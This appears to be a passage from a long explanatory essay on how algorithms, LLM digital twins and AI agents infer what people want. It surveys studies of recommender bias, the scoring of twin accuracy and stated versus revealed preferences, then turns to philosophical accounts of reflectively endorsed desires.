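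A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. It found no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount. Algorithms trained on these choices still favoured own-group recommenders, by 3.3 places when the choices were rushed and 1.9 when they were unhurried.

An algorithm can show more bias than the choices it learned from because ranking turns small differences into a fixed order. If people pick a film 21% of the time when someone from their own group recommends it, and 18% of the time otherwise, a good predictor ranks the film recommended by their own group higher every time. Better prediction makes the mistake more consistent, as with the software trained on tired radiologists' reports.

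Agan and colleagues then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranked posts from a user's existing friends, and People You May Know suggested new ones. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The theory therefore predicts more bias in News Feed.

For the US audit, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. When users wanted two posts equally, News Feed ranked the one from a friend of their own race 1.19 places higher on average. Their ratings showed no significant preference between the two groups of friends. The users didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 the researchers asked guessed it, which makes it less likely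 that they were hiding a preference.

The audit of People You May Know, with 436 of the same users, found no detectable bias and ruled out an effect larger than about 0.19 places. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, News Feed favoured the user's own group by 1.11 places. People You May Know again showed no detectable bias, but the smaller sample could have missed an effect of up to about 0.84 places.

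An advantage of 1.19 places in a list of 60 is small. News Feed rankings also rose with users' stated preferences, so the algorithm had learned something about what people wanted to see, though not very much, since own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' preferences still ranked above out-group posts in the next quarter up. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the two algorithms is only suggestive, because the algorithms differ in other ways. For example, users rated suggested friends by familiarity, which is not the same as how much they wanted to befriend them.

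The audit also compared what users said with what they did. Among the ten posts that users rated most highly, 44.7% came from their own group. Among the first ten that News Feed showed them, 50.5% did. For a subset of 104 users, the researchers recorded the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on, and 59.9% of those came from their own group. So the feed fell between what users said they wanted and what they engaged with. If an algorithm forecast their reactions perfectly and ranked posts accordingly, it would probably move the feed further from their stated preferences. (Some of the 59.9% may be the feed's own doing, since people can only react to posts they have seen.)

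In a 2026 conceptual paper without new data, Lerman gives a reason to expect this pattern elsewhere. Fast reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and a system rewarded for accuracy will learn mostly from them. People also rely more on mental shortcuts when they have too much information, which makes them more predictable. A platform's predictions could therefore become more accurate simply because its users are overwhelmed. Lerman links this to polarisation and poor mental health, but notes that researchers still dispute whether social media harms mental health.

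### What Twitter's users thought of their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the ranking algorithm of Twitter (now X) with a chronological feed in February 2023. The algorithm predicted how likely a user was to engage with each tweet, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with this ranking.

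In the study, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a randomly chosen chronological one about 52 times in 100. So ranking for engagement also favoured tweets that users said they preferred, but the benefit was tiny for a system with so much data on its users' behaviour.

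For political tweets, however, users rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological one. On the same assumption, its selection would win about 45 of 100 comparisons. The political tweets the algorithm picked expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, its picks also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and left readers with a worse opinion of that side. They made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

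The researchers also worked out what each user would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same twenty or so tweets by stated preference. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

On Facebook, by contrast, users' stated preferences were more even-handed between races and religions than the algorithm was. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate rather than just a reflex. If so, a system that faithfully followed people's considered preferences might give them a more one-sided feed. Anyone who thinks such a feed would be bad for users, or for the country, needs an argument about interests, because the users have already said what they want.

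The study is limited to one algorithm at one time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Ranking by stated preference could also give different results with more than twenty tweets to choose from. Perhaps people would welcome civil posts from the other side, but the pool contained few of them.

### Recommending what people would ideally like

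The two audits compared existing feeds with what users said about them. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) instead changed what people saw. They built systems that made personalised recommendations in real time, based either on a person's actual preferences or on what that person would ideally prefer. They tested the systems with 6,488 people in a pre-registered experiment, meaning they had filed its plan in advance.

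Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them were more likely to feel better off and that their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more. A company that judged the two systems by clicks would have picked the one people valued less.

This is the most direct evidence that changing a recommender's objective can help its users, but it relies on self-reports. People who have just received what they think they ought to like may feel they have spent their time well, even if they would not stick with such recommendations for a year. The drop in clicks was modest, which suggests that people's actual and ideal preferences overlapped a good deal.

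Recommendations based on ordinary behaviour can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that consumers gained substantially from personalised rankings compared with a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists usually estimate such gains from what people choose, so this result partly relies on the assumption that choices reveal wants. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for ordinary shopping.

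Uğurel and Yabe study recommendations for places to go. A popular restaurant across town may suit someone's tastes perfectly and still not be worth the traffic. Suppose the meal is worth 10 to her and avoiding the journey is worth 12. A system that has learned that she likes such restaurants will recommend it, and if she goes, she will be 2 worse off than if she had stayed at home. Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system should recommend an outing only if it estimates a high enough probability that the outing will be worth the trip, or that the user would not have found something much better on her own. If no option passes, the system can recommend nothing. They test these rules on simulated travellers, which lets them see what each traveller would have done without the recommendation but doesn't show how real people would respond.

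### Using a platform one would rather abolish

In the two-selves model, the decision to open the app is still good evidence of what the user wants, because her reflective self opens it only if she expects to gain. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation in which even that decision can mislead, although nobody acts on impulse.

Their explanation is that a popular product can make life worse for people who don't use it. A student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it may be left out. An earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), makes the same point about luxury brands, since not owning them can mark a person as low in status.

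Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student would be happiest if Instagram did not exist, and score that situation as 0. Using it along with everyone else puts her at −10, because it takes up her evenings. Being the only one of her friends not on it puts her at −60. Since her friends use it, she is right to use it too, and someone would have to pay her 50 to leave. The standard way of measuring what consumers gain from a product takes everyone else's use as given, so it would value Instagram at 50 to her, even though she is 10 worse off than she would be if it did not exist.

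A 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues reports experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. On the standard measure, both platforms made students better off, but the result turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. According to the paper, a large share of active users on both platforms preferred that the platform did not exist. The results may not carry over to older people, whose social lives probably depend less on these two apps. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, discusses what governments might do about such traps.

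A recommender could predict every one of the student's visits, and she might stand by each visit after thinking it over. The recommender would still have no record of her preference for a world without the platform, because her phone never offers her that option. More data on her visits wouldn't reveal this preference, and neither would slowing her down or asking whether she had enjoyed a particular video. Someone would have to ask her about the platform as a whole and make clear that her friends would leave too.

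## What digital twins of real people reproduce

A researcher who wanted to know whether the student would prefer a world without Instagram could simply ask her. Companies now also sell access to digital twins, so the researcher could instead ask a language model meant to answer as she would, which can take any number of surveys. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these companies, Simile, recently raised $100 million. Even if the twin's answers match the student's, whether it knows what she wants depends on how researchers score the match and on whether her own answers were right.

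### How to build and score a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer first talked to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. Participants then completed a personality questionnaire and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects like politics, religion and family. They also played economic games for real money. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile and a fourth holds equity in it, as the paper declares.)

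The researchers make a twin by putting a person's interview transcript and survey answers into the prompt of an existing model and instructing it to imitate that person. They then ask it questions the person has already answered, leaving those answers out of the prompt. For the 2026 revision of the paper, they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with interview questions, so that the model could not copy the answers from the transcript. The model can still infer some answers from the interview. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

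The table gives the share of 150 General Social Survey questions on which each kind of prediction matched the person's answer.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| A twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| A twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
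| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often adjust a twin's score because of the inconsistency measured in the last row. People don't always answer the same question the same way, because they misread it, have no firm view or change their minds. A twin that fails to predict a more or less random answer hasn't missed any fact about the participant. So researchers divide the twin's score by the participant's agreement with her own answers when she is asked again. Here 72.8 divided by 79.5 gives about 92%. Earlier versions of the paper reported 85% on this basis, and later studies still quote that figure.

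The adjustment raises every method's score, including the scores of methods that use no information about the individual. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 59.3% before the adjustment and 75% after it. Adjusted scores can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone picks answer A four times out of five and answer B otherwise, independently each time. She will agree with herself 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time, so its adjusted score will be 118% (80 divided by 68).

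Researchers can also build twins without interviews. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions, mostly about personality but also about topics such as economic preferences and reasoning. This took almost two and a half hours on average, over four sessions. Twins built from these answers scored about 72% on held-out questions, or 88% after the adjustment. The scoring is more generous than in the table because it gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83.

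### What 500 answers add

Those scores came from a fairly narrow set of well-known surveys and experiments, some of which may have been in the model's training data. To test the twins on new material, Peng and 22 co-authors ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people. They filed their plans in advance and measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. The twins answered the same questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no information about the person.

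| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The gap in accuracy between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The gap between the first and third rows is, but it is only 0.014, which amounts to less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

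The correlation column instead shows, for each outcome, whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in this sense, and 0 would be no relation. The earlier answers did raise the correlation, though Peng and colleagues note that 0.197 is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Other models and settings did little better, reaching 0.232 at most.

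Accuracy can be high when correlation is not. In an invented example, five people rate a job advert 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a 1-to-7 scale. A model that outputs 5 for everyone is wrong by 1.2 points on average, so its accuracy is 0.80. Another model outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It puts all five people in the right order but is two points too low each time, so its accuracy is 0.67. The first model's twins are more accurate, even though they all give the same answer.

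The real twins were somewhat like the first model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin given all of a person's earlier answers was also closer to the model with no personal information than to that person.

### Predicting the average for everyone

If predicting the same answer for everyone can score this well, an obvious test is to predict the average answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) did this with four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the one from the 19 studies. It predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging the other participants' answers. This beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

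The comparison favors the average in one respect, because computing the average requires other people's answers to the question the twin is supposed to predict, and twins are often built to avoid the need for such a survey. The result therefore shows that a model can get a score like the twins' without any information about the individual, but not that twins are useless for new questions. Researchers have rarely checked for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical studies that used language models to stand in for people, and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across multiple questions. None of the six reported how well the average would have predicted those answers.

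Ahn and colleagues then measured how much there was to know about each person beyond the average answer. They split each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it. Some of this deviation is noise, which changes when the person answers again. The rest is stable and has two parts: a general tendency to give high or low answers, and views specific to the question, such as liking jazz more than most people do but coriander less.

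In Twin-2K-500, where participants answered some questions twice, noise made up 38.8% of the variation in these deviations, the general tendency 6.4%, and question-specific views the remaining 54.8%. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so much of what the twins missed was predictable by other means. A twin meant to stand in for one particular person, such as an unconscious patient, needs to capture that person's question-specific views.

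The twins did contain some information about individuals. In the 19 studies, they accounted for 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations from the average. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins to the wrong people, that share fell to almost zero.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that group results can't show whether twins' answers contain information about the individuals they represent. Shuffling the answers among participants would not change the group's average or spread of opinion. A company that only wants to know what share of customers will like a new flavour may not care about this. But a match between group results gives no reason to trust a twin's answer about a particular customer.

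Further training on human answers, called fine-tuning, can make twins more lifelike as a group but worse at matching individuals. In the 19 studies, it raised the typical spread of a model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the fine-tuned model captured less than half as much of the participants' question-specific views as it had before.

### When twins do better

The twins in the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues did considerably better than this. They beat always guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, which would be hard to do without information about individuals. The researchers also compared the twins of 200 participants with a generic model that had no personal information. The twins' answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the generic model's 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts matched the generic model more often (75%)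 than the person (61%).

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) also got better results in *Synthetic Personalities*, using a long-running German survey not designed for building twins. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, and their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure from the 19 studies. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Dutch data, with less encouraging results. A model with no personal information matched people's exact answers to the survey's regular questions about 48% of the time, and the best twins matched them about 54% of the time. The twins were least accurate on subjective questions and for people with rare answer patterns.

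The most likely explanation for these differences is how closely the information in the prompt relates to the question. Twins that predict one General Social Survey answer can use the person's answers to the rest of the survey, which Park and colleagues describe as like predicting like. Peng and colleagues asked about many subjects that their participants' earlier answers barely touched on. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset, where twins captured much more of people's individual views on ten questions about which policies they supported than on 29 others, even though there was almost as much to capture on those. They caution that this doesn't establish whether the prompts lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Information of the wrong kind may not help at all. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues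 (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person. Giving the models that person's social media posts did not consistently improve the results.

Newer models probably explain less of the difference. Park and colleagues also tested a much smaller model that anyone can download. Given the same interviews and survey answers, it matched 69.0% of responses, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

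The economic games are an exception to these better results. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of real money to share with someone else. Interviews and survey answers helped the model predict what else participants would say, but twins with this information predicted choices in the games no better than twins with demographic facts alone, and no better than guessing the average choice. People did not choose at random, since their choices two weeks later were much closer to their original ones than any of these twins' predictions were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and the values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

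### When the person's own answer is wrong

A twin that perfectly reproduces a person's answers also reproduces any mistakes she makes about herself.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be a mistake of this kind. The researchers showed 50 people pairs of email-writing situations and asked which email they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort they took to write, the importance of the recipient, and whether they were routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four features by how much each had mattered to them.

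People ranked urgency as the most important feature, but across the 16 situations it had no relation to which emails they wanted help with. Effort had by far the strongest relation. Lai and colleagues then wrote simple rules to predict the choices. A rule that weighted the four features by people's rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule that weighted them according to people's choices was right 61.3% of the time.

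Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which seems too strong. The average ranks of urgency and effort were almost the same, at 2.06 and 2.18, and the better rule was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate. Urgency may also matter for some emails and not others. Participants seemed keener on help with urgent emails when those emails were routine, though with only 16 situations this could be chance. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study compares what people say about particular cases with what they say about their reasons. Still, the result is a plausible example of people knowing which option they prefer without knowing why.

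Suppose a researcher built a twin of one participant and asked it which feature mattered most to her. If the twin answered "urgency", it would match her ranking and count as correct. An email program that relied on this answer might offer to draft her urgent one-line replies and leave her to struggle with a long report that isn't due until next week.

Dividing the twin's score by the participant's agreement with herself would not correct this. If she would name urgency again in two weeks, her answer counts as reliable, and in the analysis by Ahn and colleagues it would be part of the stable signal that a good twin should recover. Retesting identifies only errors that vary between occasions, so an error she makes every time looks the same as a firm opinion, as the missed fractures did when half the radiologists were tired.

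Twins don't copy every mistake, however. When Peng and colleagues asked questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to get them right even when the people did not, which lowered the twins' accuracy score. Getting these answers right does not necessarily bring a twin closer to what the person would think if she were better informed, because the twins also differed from the people in ways unrelated to knowledge. For example, they were more accepting of algorithms that make hiring decisions and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. The twins shared these tendencies, so the tendencies probably came from the underlying model, and there is no reason to think that each person would adopt them on reflection.

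### Written instructions against past choices

If people are poor at explaining what they want, an AI agent might do better by learning from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang, tests this with lotteries. 267 US adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Later they chose between 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. Their own choices and the agents' could both affect their pay, so they had good reason to take the task seriously.

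An agent that saw a participant's past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw the written instructions and 65% for an agent that saw neither. The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Choices are still an efficient source of information, because seeing two of them could be enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

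The researchers argue that the instructions did worse because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. They had the AI model Claude describe each participant's preferences from the same 13 past choices, and an agent using these descriptions predicted 73% of the new choices. A written description can therefore convey nearly as much as the choices do, but most people didn't write one that good.

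The experiment supports this claim for forecasting choices between lotteries. It is weaker evidence about which agent better serves what people want, because it scores both agents on how well they predict choices. Someone might write, "Pick whichever lottery pays more on average," and mean it, but keep taking the safer option when he chooses for himself. Each time he does, the agent that has learned his habit scores higher than the one that follows his instructions.

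Some of the questions may have produced cases like this. Suppose someone chooses a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then chooses a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. (The prizes are invented, but the experiment used these probabilities.) The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so according to the standard theory of rational choice she should have chosen the same way both times. Such reversals are common and are called Allais-type patterns, after the economist Maurice Allais.

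For each additional pattern of this kind that a participant showed, accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with written instructions and 2.6 for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that participants who showed more of these patterns may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. It is also possible that some of them would regard the reversals as mistakes and wrote instructions describing how they would rather choose. The two explanations predict the same scores. In their conclusion, Ellis and Huang note that when people's statements and choices diverge, for example because they overvalue immediate rewards, it may be unclear which reflect their true preferences.

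### Choosing between whole lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories described things like a person's career, family, income and age at death. The researchers also put the question to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. The model and a person agreed about 66% of the time, or 68% if the model reasoned before answering.

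GPT-5.4 predicts a stranger's choice between two lives better than another person's choice does. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model understands people better than they understand one another. Suppose 70% of people choose life A and 30% choose life B. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time, since there is a 49% chance that both choose A and a 9% chance that both choose B. A model that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time. It does better because it always makes the majority's choice, much as the average answer outperforms a digital twin. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most people truly preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs.

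The researchers also gave the model information about each respondent, including age, marital status and answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like work, money and risk. This did not meaningfully improve the results. They say their study cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

The paper's claim is about populations, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, the income values it placed on the life stories closely tracked those implied by people's choices. The income it traded for a longer life was also within 50% of the human figure. The model couldn't have learned these results from its training data, because the researchers had not yet published them. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but its estimate of how much income a longer life is worth was further from the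 human figure. Without reasoning, it was about five times as sensitive as people were to the order of the two stories, and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether such models recover what people value or reproduce their biases.

The respondents' answers are self-reports about lives that none of them will lead. These answers may be better evidence of what people want than everyday behaviour is, because temptation has little influence on a choice between two completed lives. But respondents typically spent only about two minutes on each pair. When some of them saw the same pair again four weeks later, 74% chose the same life as before. The survey did not ask the other 26% which of their two answers they would stand by.

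## What it means to endorse a wish on reflection

A person may pick one life story today and the other next month. Asking which answer she would stand by assumes that something could settle the matter, and philosophers have proposed several tests. Harry Frankfurt asks which of her present desires she wants to act on. Others ask what she would choose with full information, and Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she is now.

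A job offer shows how these questions can have different answers. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. Suppose, to add some invented details, that the professor is tempted mainly because a rival has just moved to a grander job. He dislikes this envy and would rather be guided by his attachment to his students. He also knows little about the work in Los Angeles, which uses methods he has never learned. He would love these methods once he had mastered them, but that would take years, and he is easily discouraged.

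### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's account comes from a 1971 paper on free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the job. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's *will* as the desire that produces action, and a *second-order volition* as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour, because he doesn't want it to lead him to take the drug.

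Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug, also wants to stay off it, and wants the desire to stay off it to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moves him, in Frankfurt's words, quoted in course notes from Pomona College. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that Frankfurt counts the addict's will as unfree because the desire he acts on is not the one he wants to act on.

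Two other addicts in Frankfurt's paper behave the same way. One is happy to be addicted. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which one he acts on. Someone who predicted that all three would take the drug tonight would be right each time, yet only the unwilling addict has an endorsed wish to stay off it. The two-selves model describes a milder version of the unwilling addict's conflict, in which a user keeps scrolling after her reflective self has had enough.

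The professor wants to act on his attachment to his students, so on this account his endorsed wish is to stay at Harvard. If he accepts out of envy, he will resemble the unwilling addict.

A researcher could find out whether he endorses his wish to stay by asking him, because second-order volitions are desires he already has. But he may not know that most of those students are leaving in June. Frankfurt's definition doesn't require him to know, so his wish counts as endorsed even if he would drop it if he knew.

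Gary Watson raised a different problem in 1975. A second-order desire is still only a desire, and it isn't clear why it should represent the person's own view any more than the desires it is about. If it needs a third-order desire to back it, that desire needs backing too. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress, and thought a person could end it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. That may be true, but people also commit themselves decisively when they are misinformed, or because their parents taught them to be ashamed of ambition.

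### What an informed self would choose

The informed-desire account deals directly with missing information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds it up in steps, starting from the view that something is good for a person if and only if she desires it. This fails for someone who wants a strong drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects. An obvious repair is to ask what she would desire if she had full information about the drug and its consequences. But she would also need to know about the alternatives and be able to understand what she was told. And even a clear description of two films won't tell her how watching them would affect her. The full version therefore asks what she would desire if she

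- had full information about every life open to her,
- could understand that information,
- had experienced all of those lives, and
- made no mistakes in reasoning about how to get what she wants.

Some full-information theories require less knowledge than others. Henry Sidgwick, who considered the idea in 1874, appealed to perfect information, while Brandt required only knowledge of established facts (Murphy 1999). Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of these theories' appeal. Nobody expects to become fully informed, but the motivations that count are still the person's own, so her good depends on something in her.

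Most of these philosophers were trying to define a person's good, or interests. Someone who thinks interests depend on other things, such as health and friendship, can still use these definitions as accounts of what a person would endorse.

If the professor had lived both lives and mastered the new methods, he would choose Los Angeles at once, so the informed-desire account favours accepting. But the man making that choice has skills and tastes that the actual professor lacks. Shemmer makes this objection with an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well. Informed selves can also lack needs that actual people have. The blog post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to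 see a film. She would benefit from looking up the times, but her informed self already knows them and so wouldn't want to.

Railton's account avoids both difficulties by treating the informed self as an adviser to the actual person. He presented it in *Moral Realism* (1986) and in another paper that year, where he identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Frankfurt also relies on desires about desires, but he attributes them to the actual person, while Railton attributes them to the informed self and makes them about what the actual person should want.

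The adviser knows the professor would probably give up on the new methods before he was good enough to enjoy them. So the adviser would want him to want a year in Los Angeles as a visitor, with his job at Harvard waiting for him. The adviser would have no use for such a visit himself, since he already knows what he would find.

| Account | Question about the professor | Endorsed wish |
|---|---|---|
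| Frankfurt | Which of his present desires does he want to act on? | Decline |
| Informed desire | What would he choose if he fully knew both lives? | Accept |
| Railton | What would his informed self want him to want, as he is now? | Visit for a year |

A forecaster who knew how often the professor acts on envy might correctly predict that he will accept. The forecast would also match the informed-desire answer, but only by luck, because it isn't based on the work he would come to love.

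### Too many informed selves

Railton's account assumes that the professor has a single informed self with definite advice to give. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, much of his case depends on two claims: people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can prevent someone from experiencing another without bias. If the informed professor lives out a career at Harvard and then one in Los Angeles, he will experience Los Angeles with memories of thirty further years at Harvard, which the actual professor would not have.

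Sobel considers giving the informed self amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But recalling a life all at once, with an outlook shaped by many other lives, may be very different from living it. A quiet career that felt rich at the time might seem dull to someone who has just remembered fifty more exciting ones. Recovering all the memories might also drive the informed self mad. Even if he stayed sane, he might find the actual professor's life so limited by comparison that he thought the professor would be better off dead, much as someone might judge their own life after a serious brain injury by what they had lost.

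The professor's outlook at 40 will also differ from his outlook at 60, so the informed versions of him at those ages may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the idea of a fully informed adviser is coherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, notes that choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged, whereas choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

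The simplest reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that these arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. If she needs to know only what she is capable of knowing, the problem largely disappears, and he suggests that Rosati might accept such an account. For the professor, this might mean a long visit, frank conversations with people who have made the same move, and time to think. But the answer then depends on what information is available. Loeb warns that if this information is limited to the science of a person's own day, what is good for her will depend implausibly on when she lives.

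Other replies reject the claim that judging a life requires living it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* says that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't think this is a reason to give him heroin. *Against utilitarianism*, a blog post surveying responses to Sobel, describes a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa that also defends judging a life from outside. Stephen Campbell, in another thesis from that year, proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting that the ranking will be rough, as it is when people compare flavours of ice cream.

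*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* offers a more elaborate solution. It discusses *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very capable AI act on what people would want if their wishes were extrapolated in certain ways. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person, who start from different ages and develop differently, and letting them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. Each member lives only one life, so none needs amnesia, and the vote combines their conflicting advice. The post concedes that members might still think the actual person better off dead, and that someone would have to decide which versions to include.

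It also distinguishes defining what is of value to a person from estimating it. A definition has to give plausible answers in every case, but an AI's estimate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This is a fair defence of rough methods, provided there is something to estimate. But when informed selves disagree, the voting rule can determine the result. Suppose that 100 simulated professors rank the options like this:

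| Number of professors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Accept | Visit | Decline |
| 35 | Decline | Visit | Accept |
| 25 | Visit | Decline | Accept |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the professor should accept. If the top two options go to a run-off, declining beats accepting by 60 to 40. If the options are compared in pairs, visiting wins, beating accepting by 60 to 40 and declining by 65 to 35. Better simulations of the professor would not show which rule to use.

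### When the adviser is a stranger

Even if there were only one informed self, the person might not care what that self wanted. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self, acting as her adviser, needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the person has no empathy, her adviser's wish that she would stop may not matter to her. Someone who hates chocolate likewise has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. In Shemmer's account of this objection, Rosati says such a person may argue that the informed self is not really her.

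Rosati thinks the adviser's views can carry authority even if the adviser is not the same person in the ordinary sense, provided those views answer the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view. She also worries that someone changed enough to be fully informed may have acquired traits that the original person would find repugnant.

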